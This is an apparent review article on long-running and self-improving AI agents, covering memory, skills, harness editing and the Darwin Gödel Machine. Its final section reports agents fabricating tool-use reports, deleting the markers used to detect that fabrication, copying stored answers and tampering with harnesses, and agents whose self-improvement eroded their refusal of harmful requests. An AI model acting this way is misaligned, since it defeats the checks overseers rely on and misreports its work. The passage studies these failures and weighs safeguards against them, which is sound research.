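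Lin and Carlini came to opposite conclusions about errors. Carlini blocked changes that broke existing code. Lin found that requiring every change to be correct brought the whole system to a halt, as many agents worked on a single typo, and decided to let small errors through for other agents to fix. Lin says the error rate stayed low and steady but doesn't publish it. Tolerating errors is reasonable for code that nobody uses until a final check, but it would be a bad policy for the stock-ordering agent, whose mistakes lead to real deliveries.

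These are companies' accounts of their own tools, and each describes a project that worked at least in part. They show that agents can do useful work over several weeks, but not how often another attempt would go as well.

### ReLiveGym

Jin, Li and colleagues repeated their runs in *ReLiveGym* (October 2026). Their test replays real news, market prices and Reddit posts from March 2026 onward, at the times they originally appeared. The agent sees only what was public by the simulated time, and the clock moves only when the agent waits.

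| Task | Length | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | 4 weeks | Warn that a betting market's price is about to jump |
| Forecasts | 31 days | Keep its probabilities for 60 questions up to date |
| Resolution | 45 days | Report when events have settled a question |
| Popularity | 30 days | Pick new Reddit posts that will get at least 50 comments |
| Daily digest | 30 days | Deliver ten popular posts from the day before |
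| Price check | 14 days | Report three prices every hour |
| Company filings | 2 months | Enter the results of 33 companies in a web form |
| Broker duties | 14 days | Respond to trades and margin calls within 2 to 4 hours |

An agent that waits for weeks needs a way to decide when to wake up. Jin and colleagues compared three. With *sleep*, the agent chooses how long to sleep. With a *watcher*, it writes a small program that checks for something, such as a headline about interest rates, and wakes the agent when it appears. With *cron*, named after a standard scheduling program, the agent wakes on a fixed timetable and can add its own times.

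No method was best everywhere. These are the average scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, where 100 is perfect:

| Task | Sleep | Watcher | Cron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout news | 10.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Forecasts | 16.6 | 34.2 | −5.4 |
| Price check | 99.4 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Company filings | 23.3 | 70.9 | 83.1 |

On filings, agents that set their own alarms sometimes skipped whole days. On forecasts, agents on a timetable woke so often that they kept pushing their probabilities toward 0% or 100%, and Terra scored below zero, the score for always giving the base rate. Price checks barely need a model. Terra wrote a watcher for them and got a perfect score for $0.23, while waking the much cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna on a timetable cost $6.96 and scored 99.4.

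The most important result concerns repeated runs. Jin and colleagues split each score into

score = average + model + waking method + combination + run,

where "combination" covers models that suit a particular waking method, and "run" is whatever still differs when the same model repeats the same task with the same method. The run term accounted for the largest share of the variation on all eight tasks.

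That analysis included only the five strongest models on each task, which removes much of the difference between models. Across all eight, average forecasting scores ranged from −62 to 34. So among the strongest models, running the same setup again changes the score more than switching to another model or waking method does.

Variation between runs also makes setups hard to compare. On the broker task, scores for a single setup had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Estimating the difference between two setups to within 10 points would take about 50 runs of each, and this study ran each one three to six times. Jin and colleagues sensibly don't rank individual setups.

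Some of the variation is luck on single events, which averages out over a longer test. The rest comes from habits that last for the whole run. One Claude Haiku 4.5 agent delivered its daily digest for a week, slept for three weeks and tried to hand in everything else on the last day. The harness always kept the instructions in the context, so the agent hadn't lost them. On the popularity task, agents typically chose a sleep interval at the start and never changed it. A Qwen3.7 Plus agent that woke every six hours scored 38, and one that woke every twelve scored 5.5. A post loses all its credit six hours after it appears, so waking half as often should roughly halve the credit. The score fell by much more than that, so the slower agent must also have picked worse posts, or fewer of them.

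Good decisions varied just as much between runs. One Terra agent saw that US employment figures were due on March 6 and set its alarm for 13:40. It sent its warning, and the price fell at 13:41. None of Terra's other runs with the sleep method did this.

Jin and colleagues also tested two ways of learning from results. In one, the agent received a daily note listing its predictions and what happened. In the other, three copies of the agent started together, only the most successful copy's decisions counted each day, and the harness dropped the weaker copies on days 2 and 7. On the popularity task, using three copies improved the average score in all six combinations of model and waking method, at about 1.6 times the cost, while the notes improved it in five. Jin and colleagues prefer the copies because they were more consistent, but the notes had the higher average in four of the six combinations,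 and with so few runs either method could be better. Neither reliably helped with breakout news.

Letting a model rewrite the agent's code every three days was riskier. Rewrites by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol raised the breakout score from 11.2 to 13.3, though its runs varied too much for the gain to be certain. Luna's rewrites lowered the score to 7.3. They replaced judgment with rigid rules, including 47 headline patterns copied from past price jumps.

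### What an agent should remember

Researchers often borrow three terms from psychology for what an agent stores. Here is what they mean for the stock-ordering agent:

| Memory | What it holds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodic | Events | Supplier A's March delivery was nine days late |
| Semantic | Facts | Supplier A closes in August |
| Procedural | Ways of doing things | A script that fills in A's order form |

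A stored episode stays true but may be a poor guide to the next case, and a stored fact can go out of date. A stored procedure is the most useful of the three because the agent can run it directly, but that also makes it the most harmful when it no longer fits.

An agent that keeps everything will have trouble finding what it needs, and one that deletes freely will lose things it needs rarely but badly. *Transferable Expertise for Autonomous Agents via Real-World Case-Based Learning* (2026) describes two well-known compromises. A system called Generative Agents retrieves memories by importance, relevance and recency, and MemoryBank lets them fade with time, like human memories. A simple version of fading gives each memory a weight of

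0.5^(age / half-life).

A half-life of 30 days gives yesterday's price a weight of 0.98 and a year-old rule that one part needs a customs form a weight of 0.0002, even though the price may be wrong by tomorrow and the rule may hold for years. It would be better to set the lifetime by the kind of information, so that prices expire within days and rules stay until someone cancels them.

In *The components of agent memory*, a study from November 6, 2026, Anthropic notes that an agent has to decide what to remember before it knows what comes next. Two of its models played the video game Pokémon Red for about 10,000 steps each, with a folder for notes. Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026) reports that the older Sonnet 3.7 wrote 413 files and won one badge, while Fable 5 wrote ten files and won four. Sonnet once spent 17 steps in a row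 creating and deleting files without making a move. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, points out that this was one game per model. Fable 5 is also a much stronger model, so having fewer files may have had little to do with its badges.

Anthropic's explanation is still a useful rule for deciding what an agent should write down. Fable 5 recorded only what the game wouldn't show it again, such as strategies it had tried, and left out its money and position, which it could read off the screen. The stock-ordering agent could likewise look up prices when it needs them and keep notes on which suppliers deliver late.

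### When experience helps and when it hurts

The same study found large gains from memory on a series of questions about a database. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without, and Sonnet 5.5 improved about as much. An unchanging database is an ideal case for memory, because a lesson from one question is still true for the next.

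*Experience Rot* (2026) tested how agents perform when their experience goes out of date. Agents used a tool and then did a similar task, sometimes after the tool had changed. When their earlier experience was still valid, they succeeded 97% to 100% of the time. When it was out of date, they succeeded 46% of the time after one earlier task, 33% after three and 26% after ten. More practice made them rely more on the old method. Saving the experience in a file didn't solve this, since 60% to 73% of the agents' memory files recorded the detail that later changed.

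Experience can also mislead an agent when it comes from a different task, even if nothing else has changed. *STRATA* (2026) found that an agent with no memory succeeded on one set of simulated science tasks, while an agent with a memory system called Hermes scored −100 with one model and −80 with another. Hermes had retrieved a procedure for a task that looked similar but had the opposite goal, and the agent followed it word for word. General advice is safer than an exact procedure but helps less. Linking each procedure to a warning about its opposite raised the average score across the science tasks from 78.7 to as much as 96.7.

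Across broader sets of tasks, the gains are modest. *XferAgent* (2026), which lets agents share experience, raised success on simulated household tasks from 84.7% to 88.7%. Its gain on programming was 3.3 percentage points, or two problems out of 60. On the general-assistant questions of GAIA, it reports that every competing memory method did worse with the model Luna than no memory at all. *Use and Disuse* (2026) carried memories from one kind of task to another, such as from household tasks to science experiments, and only two methods helped in both of the cases it tried. Researchers usually run such comparisons to promote their own method, so the other methods may look worse than they are, but this bias does not easily explain why those methods did worse than no memory on GAIA.

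*When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) identifies a common cause. Memory systems generally pick whatever worked before and resembles the present task, without checking that its assumptions still hold. For example, before reusing a stored script for placing an order, an agent should check that the form still has the same fields. *LifeMem* (2026) adds that an unsorted memory fills up with irrelevant material as tasks accumulate. To prevent this, it keeps memories in separate groups.

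An agent can also repair its memory between tasks. Anthropic calls this *dreaming*, and its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says users can review the changes before they take effect. In the Pokémon study, Claude had noted that a building was on the east side of a mountain when it was on the west, so it believed it had already crossed and fell off the same ledge three times. Dreaming compared the notes with the session log and corrected the error. Starting from the same folder, Claude then crossed the mountain and reached the next city in just under 2,000 steps. The correction required the original log, which is a good reason to keep it even when the agent normally reads only its notes.

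### Forgetting when the weights change

Dreaming edits files but doesn't change the model's weights. Wang and colleagues think lifelong running will eventually require changing the weights too. Notes take up space in the context, and the agent has to find the right one, whereas knowledge trained into the weights is available immediately. But training on new material can destroy older knowledge, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*.

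A model with two weights shows why. Suppose it predicts that domestic deliveries take a days and overseas deliveries take a + b days, with a = 5 and b = 15. Its predictions of 5 and 20 days are both right. Then overseas deliveries slow to 30 days, and the company trains the model on those alone. The overseas prediction depends equally on both weights, so training raises each by 5, to a = 10 and b = 20. The overseas prediction is now correct, but the domestic prediction has risen to 10 days, although domestic deliveries still take 5. A language model has billions of shared weights, so training it on a company's purchasing could weaken almost any ability that the training examples leave out.

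Mixing in old examples is the most direct remedy. With some domestic deliveries in the training data, the model settles on a = 5 and b = 25, and both predictions are right. Another method, *elastic weight consolidation*, adds a penalty to the training error:

(λ/2) Σ F_i (w_i − w_i*)².

Here w_i* is the old value of weight i, F_i measures how much the old tasks depend on it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Domestic predictions depend only on a, so the penalty keeps a near 5 and training changes almost only b. Both remedies require someone to know which old abilities need protecting, and after months of work there may be no complete list of them.

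Engineers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. The agent may still forget things while the extra weights are active. Removing them restores the original model exactly, but also discards everything the agent learned from the new training. A bad note is easier to fix, because someone can find it, check it against the log and delete it without changing the other notes.

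## How an agent can improve itself

*Self-improvement* is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own notes, skills, code or weights and that raises its performance on new tasks. The tasks have to be new because an agent can raise its score on an old task just by saving the answer.

Retrying doesn't meet this definition. If the agent fixes auth.ts on its third attempt and saves nothing, it starts the next job no better than before. Extra computation on one task doesn't meet it either. MAKER's voting made each move more reliable, but the model and the program were the same after a million moves. AI can also speed up a company's research without changing itself. OpenAI's agents did this in October 2026, when they completed about a third of researchers' four-to-eight-hour tasks.

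The basic loop is the same for every method. A model proposes a change, a test measures whether it helps, and the harness keeps it or throws it away. The methods differ in what they change:

| What changes | How to test it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored examples and notes | Compare the entry with the correct answer to a past task | Delete the entry |
| Skills | Run the agent with and without the skill | Remove the skill's folder |
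| Harness code | Run the whole agent on a set of tasks | Restore the earlier version |
| Model weights | Compare the retrained model with the old one | Reload the old weights, which discards everything learned since |

Undoing a change restores the agent, but it doesn't reverse anything the agent did in the meantime.

### Stored examples and notes

The simplest method is to save solved examples and show them to the model on later tasks. After each task, the harness compares the agent's answer with the correct one and stores the case, or a model writes down a lesson from it. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair et al., 2026) compared several versions of this method, all using OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B. The model had to diagnose diseases from symptoms, predict criminal charges from case descriptions, and name the chemicals needed to make a given molecule.

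| What the model could read | Average accuracy | Added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 27.4% | 0 |
| 8 examples | 34.3% | 2,000 |
| 32 examples | 35.4% | 7,900 |
| All examples | 40.8% | 12,300 |
| Notes written by a model | 40.9% | 50,800 |

The notes came from Agentic Context Engineering, the playbook method described earlier. They were four times as long as the raw examples and gave the same accuracy. On nine other datasets, accuracy was 70.2% with the notes, 68.2% with all the examples and 67.0% with no examples. Showing more than 32 examples lowered accuracy on seven of the nine datasets.

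People had already labeled all these examples with the right answers, but an agent working alone often has only its own answer to save. A wrong entry is easy to delete, but the agent may already have used it to write other entries.

### Skills

A *skill* is a folder of instructions, often with scripts and reference files. The agent sees only the skill's name and description at first, and loads the rest if the skill seems useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested skills on 87 tasks in fields such as science, finance and cybersecurity. Skills written by people raised the success rate for all 18 combinations of model and harness tested, from an average of 33.9% to 50.5%.

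Skills written by the models themselves lowered success by 8.1 to 11.5 points, compared with no skills, in the three combinations where Li and colleagues tried them. Some agents never found the skills they had written. Others put effort into writing skills and had too little left for the task, or followed instructions that were wrong but stated confidently. *SoK* (2026) reports an average loss of only 1.3 points on an earlier version of the benchmark, so the size of the harm is uncertain, but neither version showed a benefit.

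This was a harsh test, because the agents wrote their skills before trying the task and had no results to learn from. *FinSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of investment tasks, also found that self-written skills usually didn't help when an agent had 12 turns to write a skill, reload it and solve the problem. The paper suggests that self-written skills might help if the agent could test and correct them over many tasks.

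Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, added the missing tests. In their system, an agent reads the record of a failed attempt, looks for the cause and writes one or two revised skills. Other agents then try the task with each revision. A separate reviewer, which doesn't see the first agent's reasoning, rejects revisions that change nothing of substance or that no agent ever loaded. The system can test up to four revisions per skill. These are the results for GPT-6 Luna on 83 SkillsBench tasks:

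| Skills | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by the model without testing | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
| Written by the model, tested and revised | 60.7% |

Testing therefore seems to matter more than who writes the skill. But the comparison with people is not quite fair, because the system tuned a separate skill for each task, while SkillsBench requires its human authors to write for a whole class of problems. The gains also varied by field. The machine-written skills reached 92% in mathematics, compared with 40% for human-written ones. In cybersecurity they did no better than no skills at all, and in finance they did slightly worse.

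Wang and colleagues add a skill only after it has worked on two further cases, which fits this evidence well. A bad skill is easy to remove if someone can trace the failures to it.

### Harness code

An agent can also rewrite the program that runs it. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a program that checks whether a move is legal, because 78% of the model's losses in a chess competition between models came from illegal moves. The program ran in ten copies of the game, and whenever it made a mistake, the model received up to five of the failed moves and revised the code. This continued until every move was legal, which took 14.5 rounds on average.

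The finished checkers prevented all illegal moves in new test runs of 145 games. With its checker, Flash won 56% and lost 38% of matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 16 two-player games. In 16 one-player games, its average score rose from 0.673 to 0.745, compared with 0.707 for Pro. In another version, the model wrote a program that played the whole game without calling a model. The program scored 0.870 on the one-player games, ahead of GPT-5.2's 0.844 at high reasoning effort, although GPT-5.2 won more of the individual games.

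Each checker works for only one game, so the agent improved at new positions but not at new games. Lee and colleagues' Meta-Harness is more general. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, reads the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far, then writes new ones. On the three classification jobs above, the best of 40 candidates scored 48.6% on held-out questions, almost 8 points more than the notes, while adding less than a quarter as much text. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On nine datasets not used in the search, the same harness averaged 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for the notes.

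Access to the full logs made the biggest difference. When the coding agent saw only code and scores, its typical candidate got 34.6% on the questions used for the search. Adding summaries of the logs raised this to 34.9%, and the raw logs raised it to 50.0%. Evidently, a summary can easily leave out the detail that explains a failure.

Two of the paper's other results are weaker than they look. A harness for olympiad mathematics raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models that Lee and colleagues call held-out, but they had used one of the five to choose the harness. Ordinary keyword search also achieved most of that gain, and the new harness beat it by only 1.3 points. On TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks, the new harness scored 76.4% and the one it started from scored 74.7%, a difference of about one and a half tasks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they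 searched for the harness and scored it on the same 89 tasks, so this result doesn't show that the harness improves performance on new tasks.

Meta-Harness also had one agent improve another, since Opus wrote harnesses mainly for other models. *Self-Harness* (2026) had three models each edit their own harness. Each model looked for patterns in its failures and proposed small changes. The system kept a change only if it passed regression tests, which check that what worked before still works. Success on held-out tasks rose in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the starting harness was deliberately minimal, which left plenty of room for improvement.

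Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*, tested whether a better harness lets an agent solve new problems or just makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve. They used Meta-Harness to optimize a harness for GPT-OSS-20B and gave the model 64 attempts at each of 100 criminal cases. The new harness raised the single-attempt success rate by 25 percentage points. But the share of cases solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%, because the model solved seven new cases and no longer solved four others. GPT-OSS-120B with the old harness solved 60%.

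The harness made the agent much more reliable but only slightly more capable. Greater reliability is valuable for a long-running agent, which usually gets one attempt at each step. It is less useful for an agent that improves by learning from its successes, because that agent needs to solve some problems it couldn't solve before.

A harness can provide those when it gives the model new information. One question in Kim and colleagues' tests was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original harness repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. The optimized harness searched for a name it had just found, reached the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

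Version control makes it easy to restore old harness code, but undoing a bad change can break later changes that depend on it.

### Model weights

An agent can improve its weights by attempting tasks, having a scoring program grade the results, and training to make the successful actions more likely. The operator then compares the new model with the old one on held-out tasks and keeps the better one. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a model with 8 billion parameters to edit its harness as well as solve tasks, without help from a stronger model. On the paper's classification tasks, the model did about as well as Meta-Harness, which used Opus to write the code. The result is encouraging for a small model, but the weights and the harness change together, so the final score doesn't measure how much each contributed.

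Weights are the hardest of the four to repair, because nobody can delete one bad lesson from them as they could a bad note.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known system for self-editing agents, *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a language model agent, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* tests changes instead. It also borrows from evolution by keeping many versions of the agent rather than one.

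The search starts from a simple coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and overwriting whole files. It then repeats these steps:

1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from the *archive*, which at first contains only the starting agent. It favors agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. **Find a weakness.** A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
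3. **Edit.** The parent makes that change to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. **Test.** The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, then more if it does well.
5. **Store.** If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score, even if it did worse than its parent.

In step 1, an agent's chance of selection is proportional to

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

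where α is its score and n is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. Suppose the archive contains three agents:

| Agent | Score | Working offspring | w | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 24% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.269 | 65% |
| C | 20% | 0 | 0.047 | 11% |

A has the best score, but the program has already tried four changes to it, so B is the most likely parent. C could still be chosen, because a change that looks bad now may lead to something good later. Two ancestors of the best agent, for example, scored lower than their own parents.

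After 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents could view part of a file and replace a single passage. They also made several attempts at each problem and had a model pick the best one. This retrying is now a lasting part of the agent, but it uses more computation on each task and accounts for part of the gain.

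Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. The Polyglot figures here cover only the 50 tasks used during the search:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the newest working agent | 23% | 14% |

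The archive mattered most, because without it one bad edit spoiled everything built on top of it and almost the whole gain disappeared. The SWE-bench score rose 19 points when the starting agent made all the edits, and letting improved agents make them added another 11, so most of the improvement came from trying many changes and testing them. The full system cost about $22,000 to run on SWE-bench, against $10,000 for the version in which the starting agent made all the edits, although that version's progress had slowed well before the end.

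The SWE-bench score comes from tasks that the system also used to choose its agents, so the transfer tests are better evidence of self-improvement. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting agent's 14.2%. When Zhang and colleagues switched the agent to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19% for the starting agent. But the agent developed on Polyglot barely improved other models' scores on that benchmark, raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%, so the paper's conclusion that the improvements carry over between models holds for one of its two agents.

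### What later systems changed

Several successors choose parents or edits differently. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its whole family line. An agent that scores 40% but has descendants scoring 55% would be a better parent than one that scores 45% but has descendants stuck at 46%. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026) lets agents share experience across family lines. On Polyglot, it develops agents on 10 tasks and tests them on 50 others. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares how several agents handled the same task before making an edit, whereas the original looked at a single failure. The comparison makes it easier to tell which behavior caused the failure.

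These systems all keep some of the improvement procedure fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent can't change the instructions that tell o1 how to look for weaknesses, which were written for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the code that solves tasks and the code that proposes improvements into one program, and lets the agent edit all of it. The model, the tests and, in the main experiments, the method for choosing parents stayed fixed. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that even this leaves out much of the wider harness.

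The new system was about as good as the original at coding and much better on other tasks. Its accuracy at predicting whether a conference would accept a paper rose from 0 to 71%, while the original's typically stayed at 0. The new system started at 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, so the first part of the gain came from learning how to submit an answer. When people adapted the original's instructions to the task by hand, the original reached 59%, which was not significantly different from 71%. An editable procedure can therefore replace that hand adaptation, but there is no clear evidence that it does better.

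Skill∞ writes its procedure for improving skills as a skill, so the agent can use it to improve both other skills and the procedure itself. The finished skills scored 60.7% with the revised procedure, up from 55.9% with the original. The most important revision was that the agent now counts a fix as confirmed only if the new attempt makes progress on the failure, and not just because the skill mentions it. Revising the procedure took about the same resources as improving eleven ordinary skills, which is modest given that 83 skills benefit.

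### Do gains feed further gains?

A better improvement procedure could find a still better one, and so on. People who expect self-improvement to accelerate usually have this in mind, but gains can feed further gains and still run out. Suppose the first improvement is worth 10 points and each one leads to another that is m times as large. If m is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total never passes 20. For any m below 1 the limit is

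10 / (1 − m).

If m is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points. The gains grow only if m is above 1.

To measure this, an experimenter would save the improvement procedure after each round, as M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on. They would give each version the same untrained agent, budget and unfamiliar tasks, and measure how much the agent improves. Estimating m requires at least three versions, because m is the ratio of one gain to the previous gain. The experiment also needs a control in which M₀ makes the second round of changes in place of M₁. If M₁ produces a better successor than M₀ does on the same budget, the first gain helped cause the second. Scores that stop at 100% would hide any acceleration, so the tasks should have an open-ended measure, such as how fast a program runs.

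*Hyperagents* comes closest to the first part of this design. After runs on paper review and robot training, Zhang and colleagues moved the resulting agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improvement procedure, let it generate up to 50 new agents, and measured how much better the best one was than the starting agent, a measure they call *imp@50*. Wang and colleagues describe testing improvement ability separately from ordinary task scores as an open problem, and imp@50 is a good start on it.

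| Carried over from the earlier run | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| The code that solves tasks | 0.10 |
| The code that proposes improvements | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is strong evidence that the agent had become better at improving agents and that the skill carried over to unfamiliar work. It had written a program for tracking scores and a memory for recording which changes had worked and why. The comparison favors the agent, though, because the original procedure usually failed to get even the answer format right in 50 tries.

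The advantage mostly disappeared in a longer run. After 200 rounds in which both procedures could keep editing themselves, the experienced one scored 0.640 and the original 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. The earlier experience gave the agent a head start, but there is no good evidence that it raised the agent's eventual limit. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains become harder at higher scores, which is plausible, but an m below 1 would produce the same pattern.

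The other two systems also provide evidence for a single step of this kind. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, improved editors produced better agents than the starting editor did, at more than twice the cost. In Skill∞, the revised procedure wrote better skills than the original, but with only two versions to compare, we can't tell whether the next gain would be larger or smaller. No experiment here has shown gains that grow from round to round, and Zhang and colleagues say that *Hyperagents* doesn't establish self-accelerating improvement.

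All three systems also left the model's weights unchanged. An agent could write itself better tools and instructions, but the same model had to use them, and Tao and colleagues acknowledge that this limits their method. Lou and colleagues hope to remove the limit by training the model on what its game-playing programs have learned, so that each round starts from a better model, but they haven't yet tried this.

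## What keeps self-improvement safe

An agent that can edit its own code can also edit the parts that keep it reliable, such as its approval checks, its logs and the tests used to choose which edits to keep. Weakening one of those parts may even raise the agent's score. Wang and colleagues call this the fundamental difficulty of self-improvement. They propose extending their two-loop design for goals so that deeper changes to the agent are made only after sustained evidence that small ones aren't enough. That works only if the agent can't edit or game the loops, and self-improving agents have already gamed simpler checks.

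### Cheating the evaluator

The model behind the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes fabricated tool use, writing that it had run the tests and that all of them had passed when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a separate search that scored each version of the agent on how well it prevented these fabrications. To detect them, they used special markers that the program wrote into its log at every real tool call. If a marker appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call instead of making one.

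One version got a perfect score after only two changes. It had removed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check found no fabrications even though they continued. The best version that didn't cheat scored 1.67 out of 2.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent and found that agents cheated more often when they could read it. Hiding the code wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the check relied on a log that the agent's own code wrote. An evaluator is protected from tampering only if the agent also can't alter the evidence it uses.

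*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes two simpler failures. In early runs without a sandbox (an isolated environment), agents found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. The researchers noticed because the agents passed a test case that was impossible to pass without copying. That case was included by accident, but it is worth adding one deliberately because it is an easy way to detect copying. In the other failure, a model judge gave the agent a higher score after a change to its wording, although the agent was no more precise at finding defects than before.

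To find out how common such changes are, Wang, Zhang and Shao (*Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna read the published records of several self-improving systems. Luna looked for edits that corrupt how a system runs, scores, selects or records its versions. It flagged at least one in 63% of the Darwin Gödel Machine's rounds and 74% of Hyperagents' rounds, but in only 18% for AFlow, a system that searches for better workflows.

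Those rates are probably too high as a measure of cheating. The definition of tampering ignores intent and whether the edit raised the score. In a test with planted examples, Luna also wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits, and at that rate a round with ten harmless edits would have a 48% chance of at least one false alarm. (Luna missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it makes errors in both directions.)

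Agents that modify themselves don't always cheat more. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured cheating on a type of programming task that wasn't used to select the agents. The starting agent cheated in 55% of 38 cases, a later version in 39% and a still later one in 32%. The count fell only from 21 to 12, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the experiment doesn't identify which edits caused it.

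### Losing safety without cheating

An agent can also become less safe even when all its scores are accurate, because the scores don't measure safety. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improved themselves in ordinary ways, through memory, workflow, tools or weights.

In a test of memory, a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B spent three rounds on routine software repair tasks from SWE-bench and wrote down strategies from its attempts. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before it had these notes, but only 54.4% with the notes in its context. The comparison can't establish whether the advice itself caused the drop or whether any long block of coding notes would have done the same.

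A simulated customer-service agent failed more suddenly. It behaved safely for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn high ratings, and by round 60 its safety had collapsed. The ratings supported its conclusion, so it was hard for the agent to recognize the mistake.

Shao and colleagues used AFlow to revise an agent's workflow over 20 rounds to raise its coding score. The winning workflow only wrote three answers and chose among them, yet the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The selection step favored detailed answers, and when someone asks for malicious code, the most detailed answer can be the most dangerous.

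The tool experiment gave agents a harmless task, for which they could write a tool, and then a similar task with a security risk. Across eight models, the agents handled the second task unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, and GPT-4o did worst at 76%. The 65.5% measures how often self-made tools lead to trouble and, unlike the memory and workflow results, isn't a before-and-after comparison. In a separate example, an agent took a tool for removing personal details from customer records and reused it on medical records, leaving in ages and postal codes that could identify patients.

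Every tested model that trained on its own generated data became less safe. One computer-use agent stopped avoiding phishing sites after training.

Simple remedies recovered only part of the loss. Telling the coding agent to treat its notes as references rather than rules raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Extra safety training for one self-trained model raised its safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its score before self-training.

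The problem also doesn't seem to fade with time. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents stored experience only from harmless household tasks. Their compliance with harmful requests rose sharply at first and never returned to its starting level. In runs of more than 800 steps, it rose further. Many of the models in these experiments are at least a year old, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones.

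Ordinary skills can disappear in the same way. *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (2026) found that changes to agents' workflows, skills, weights and memory caused them to lose abilities they had already mastered. It also reports that existing methods measured progress only on new tasks, so they could not have detected the loss.

### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | Failure it prevents | Main cost |
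|---|---|---|
| An evaluator the agent can't edit | The agent raises its score without improving | Errors in the evaluator stay until a person fixes them |
| Held-out tests of old skills and safety rules | A gain on one task hides a loss elsewhere | Extra test runs for every change |
| Saved versions and rollback | A bad change becomes permanent | Going back also removes later good changes |
| Isolated trials | An untested version damages real files or accounts | A trial may not resemble real work |
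| Limits on what may change | An edit to a tool also alters the rules around it | Some useful changes are out of reach |
| Human approval for wider permissions | A new ability brings new authority with it | Someone has to review each request |

Held-out tests are a direct way to detect the losses that Shao and colleagues found, but detecting rare failures takes many tests. If an edit makes an agent break a rule in 1% of cases, 100 tests have a 63% chance of catching at least one violation, and it takes about 300 to raise that chance to 95%.

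Tolerating small losses is also risky because they can add up. *Self-Harness*, for example, rules out only "unacceptable regressions" on held-out tasks. If the limit were a drop of one percentage point per edit, 20 accepted edits could lower the score by 20 points without breaking the rule. Statisticians have warned of the same gradual decline in repeatedly updated medical software. Comparing each new version with the original agent, as well as with the previous version, would reveal the decline.

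The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps every version and the code that led to it, so rollback is easy in principle. But Wang, Zhang and Shao found that some flagged edits from the first ten rounds survived to the end of runs of 80 to 100 rounds. Using rollback to remove such an edit at round 90 would mean discarding nearly everything that came after it.

Restoring the code may not restore the agent's behavior, because the agent could read its old notes and make the same bad change again. *State-Aware Runtime for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes a design, which nobody has built yet, that would also restore the memory and context that the model reads next. New weights also change how the model fails. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that this makes older checks in the harness obsolete, so builders should save and test the weights and the harness as a pair.

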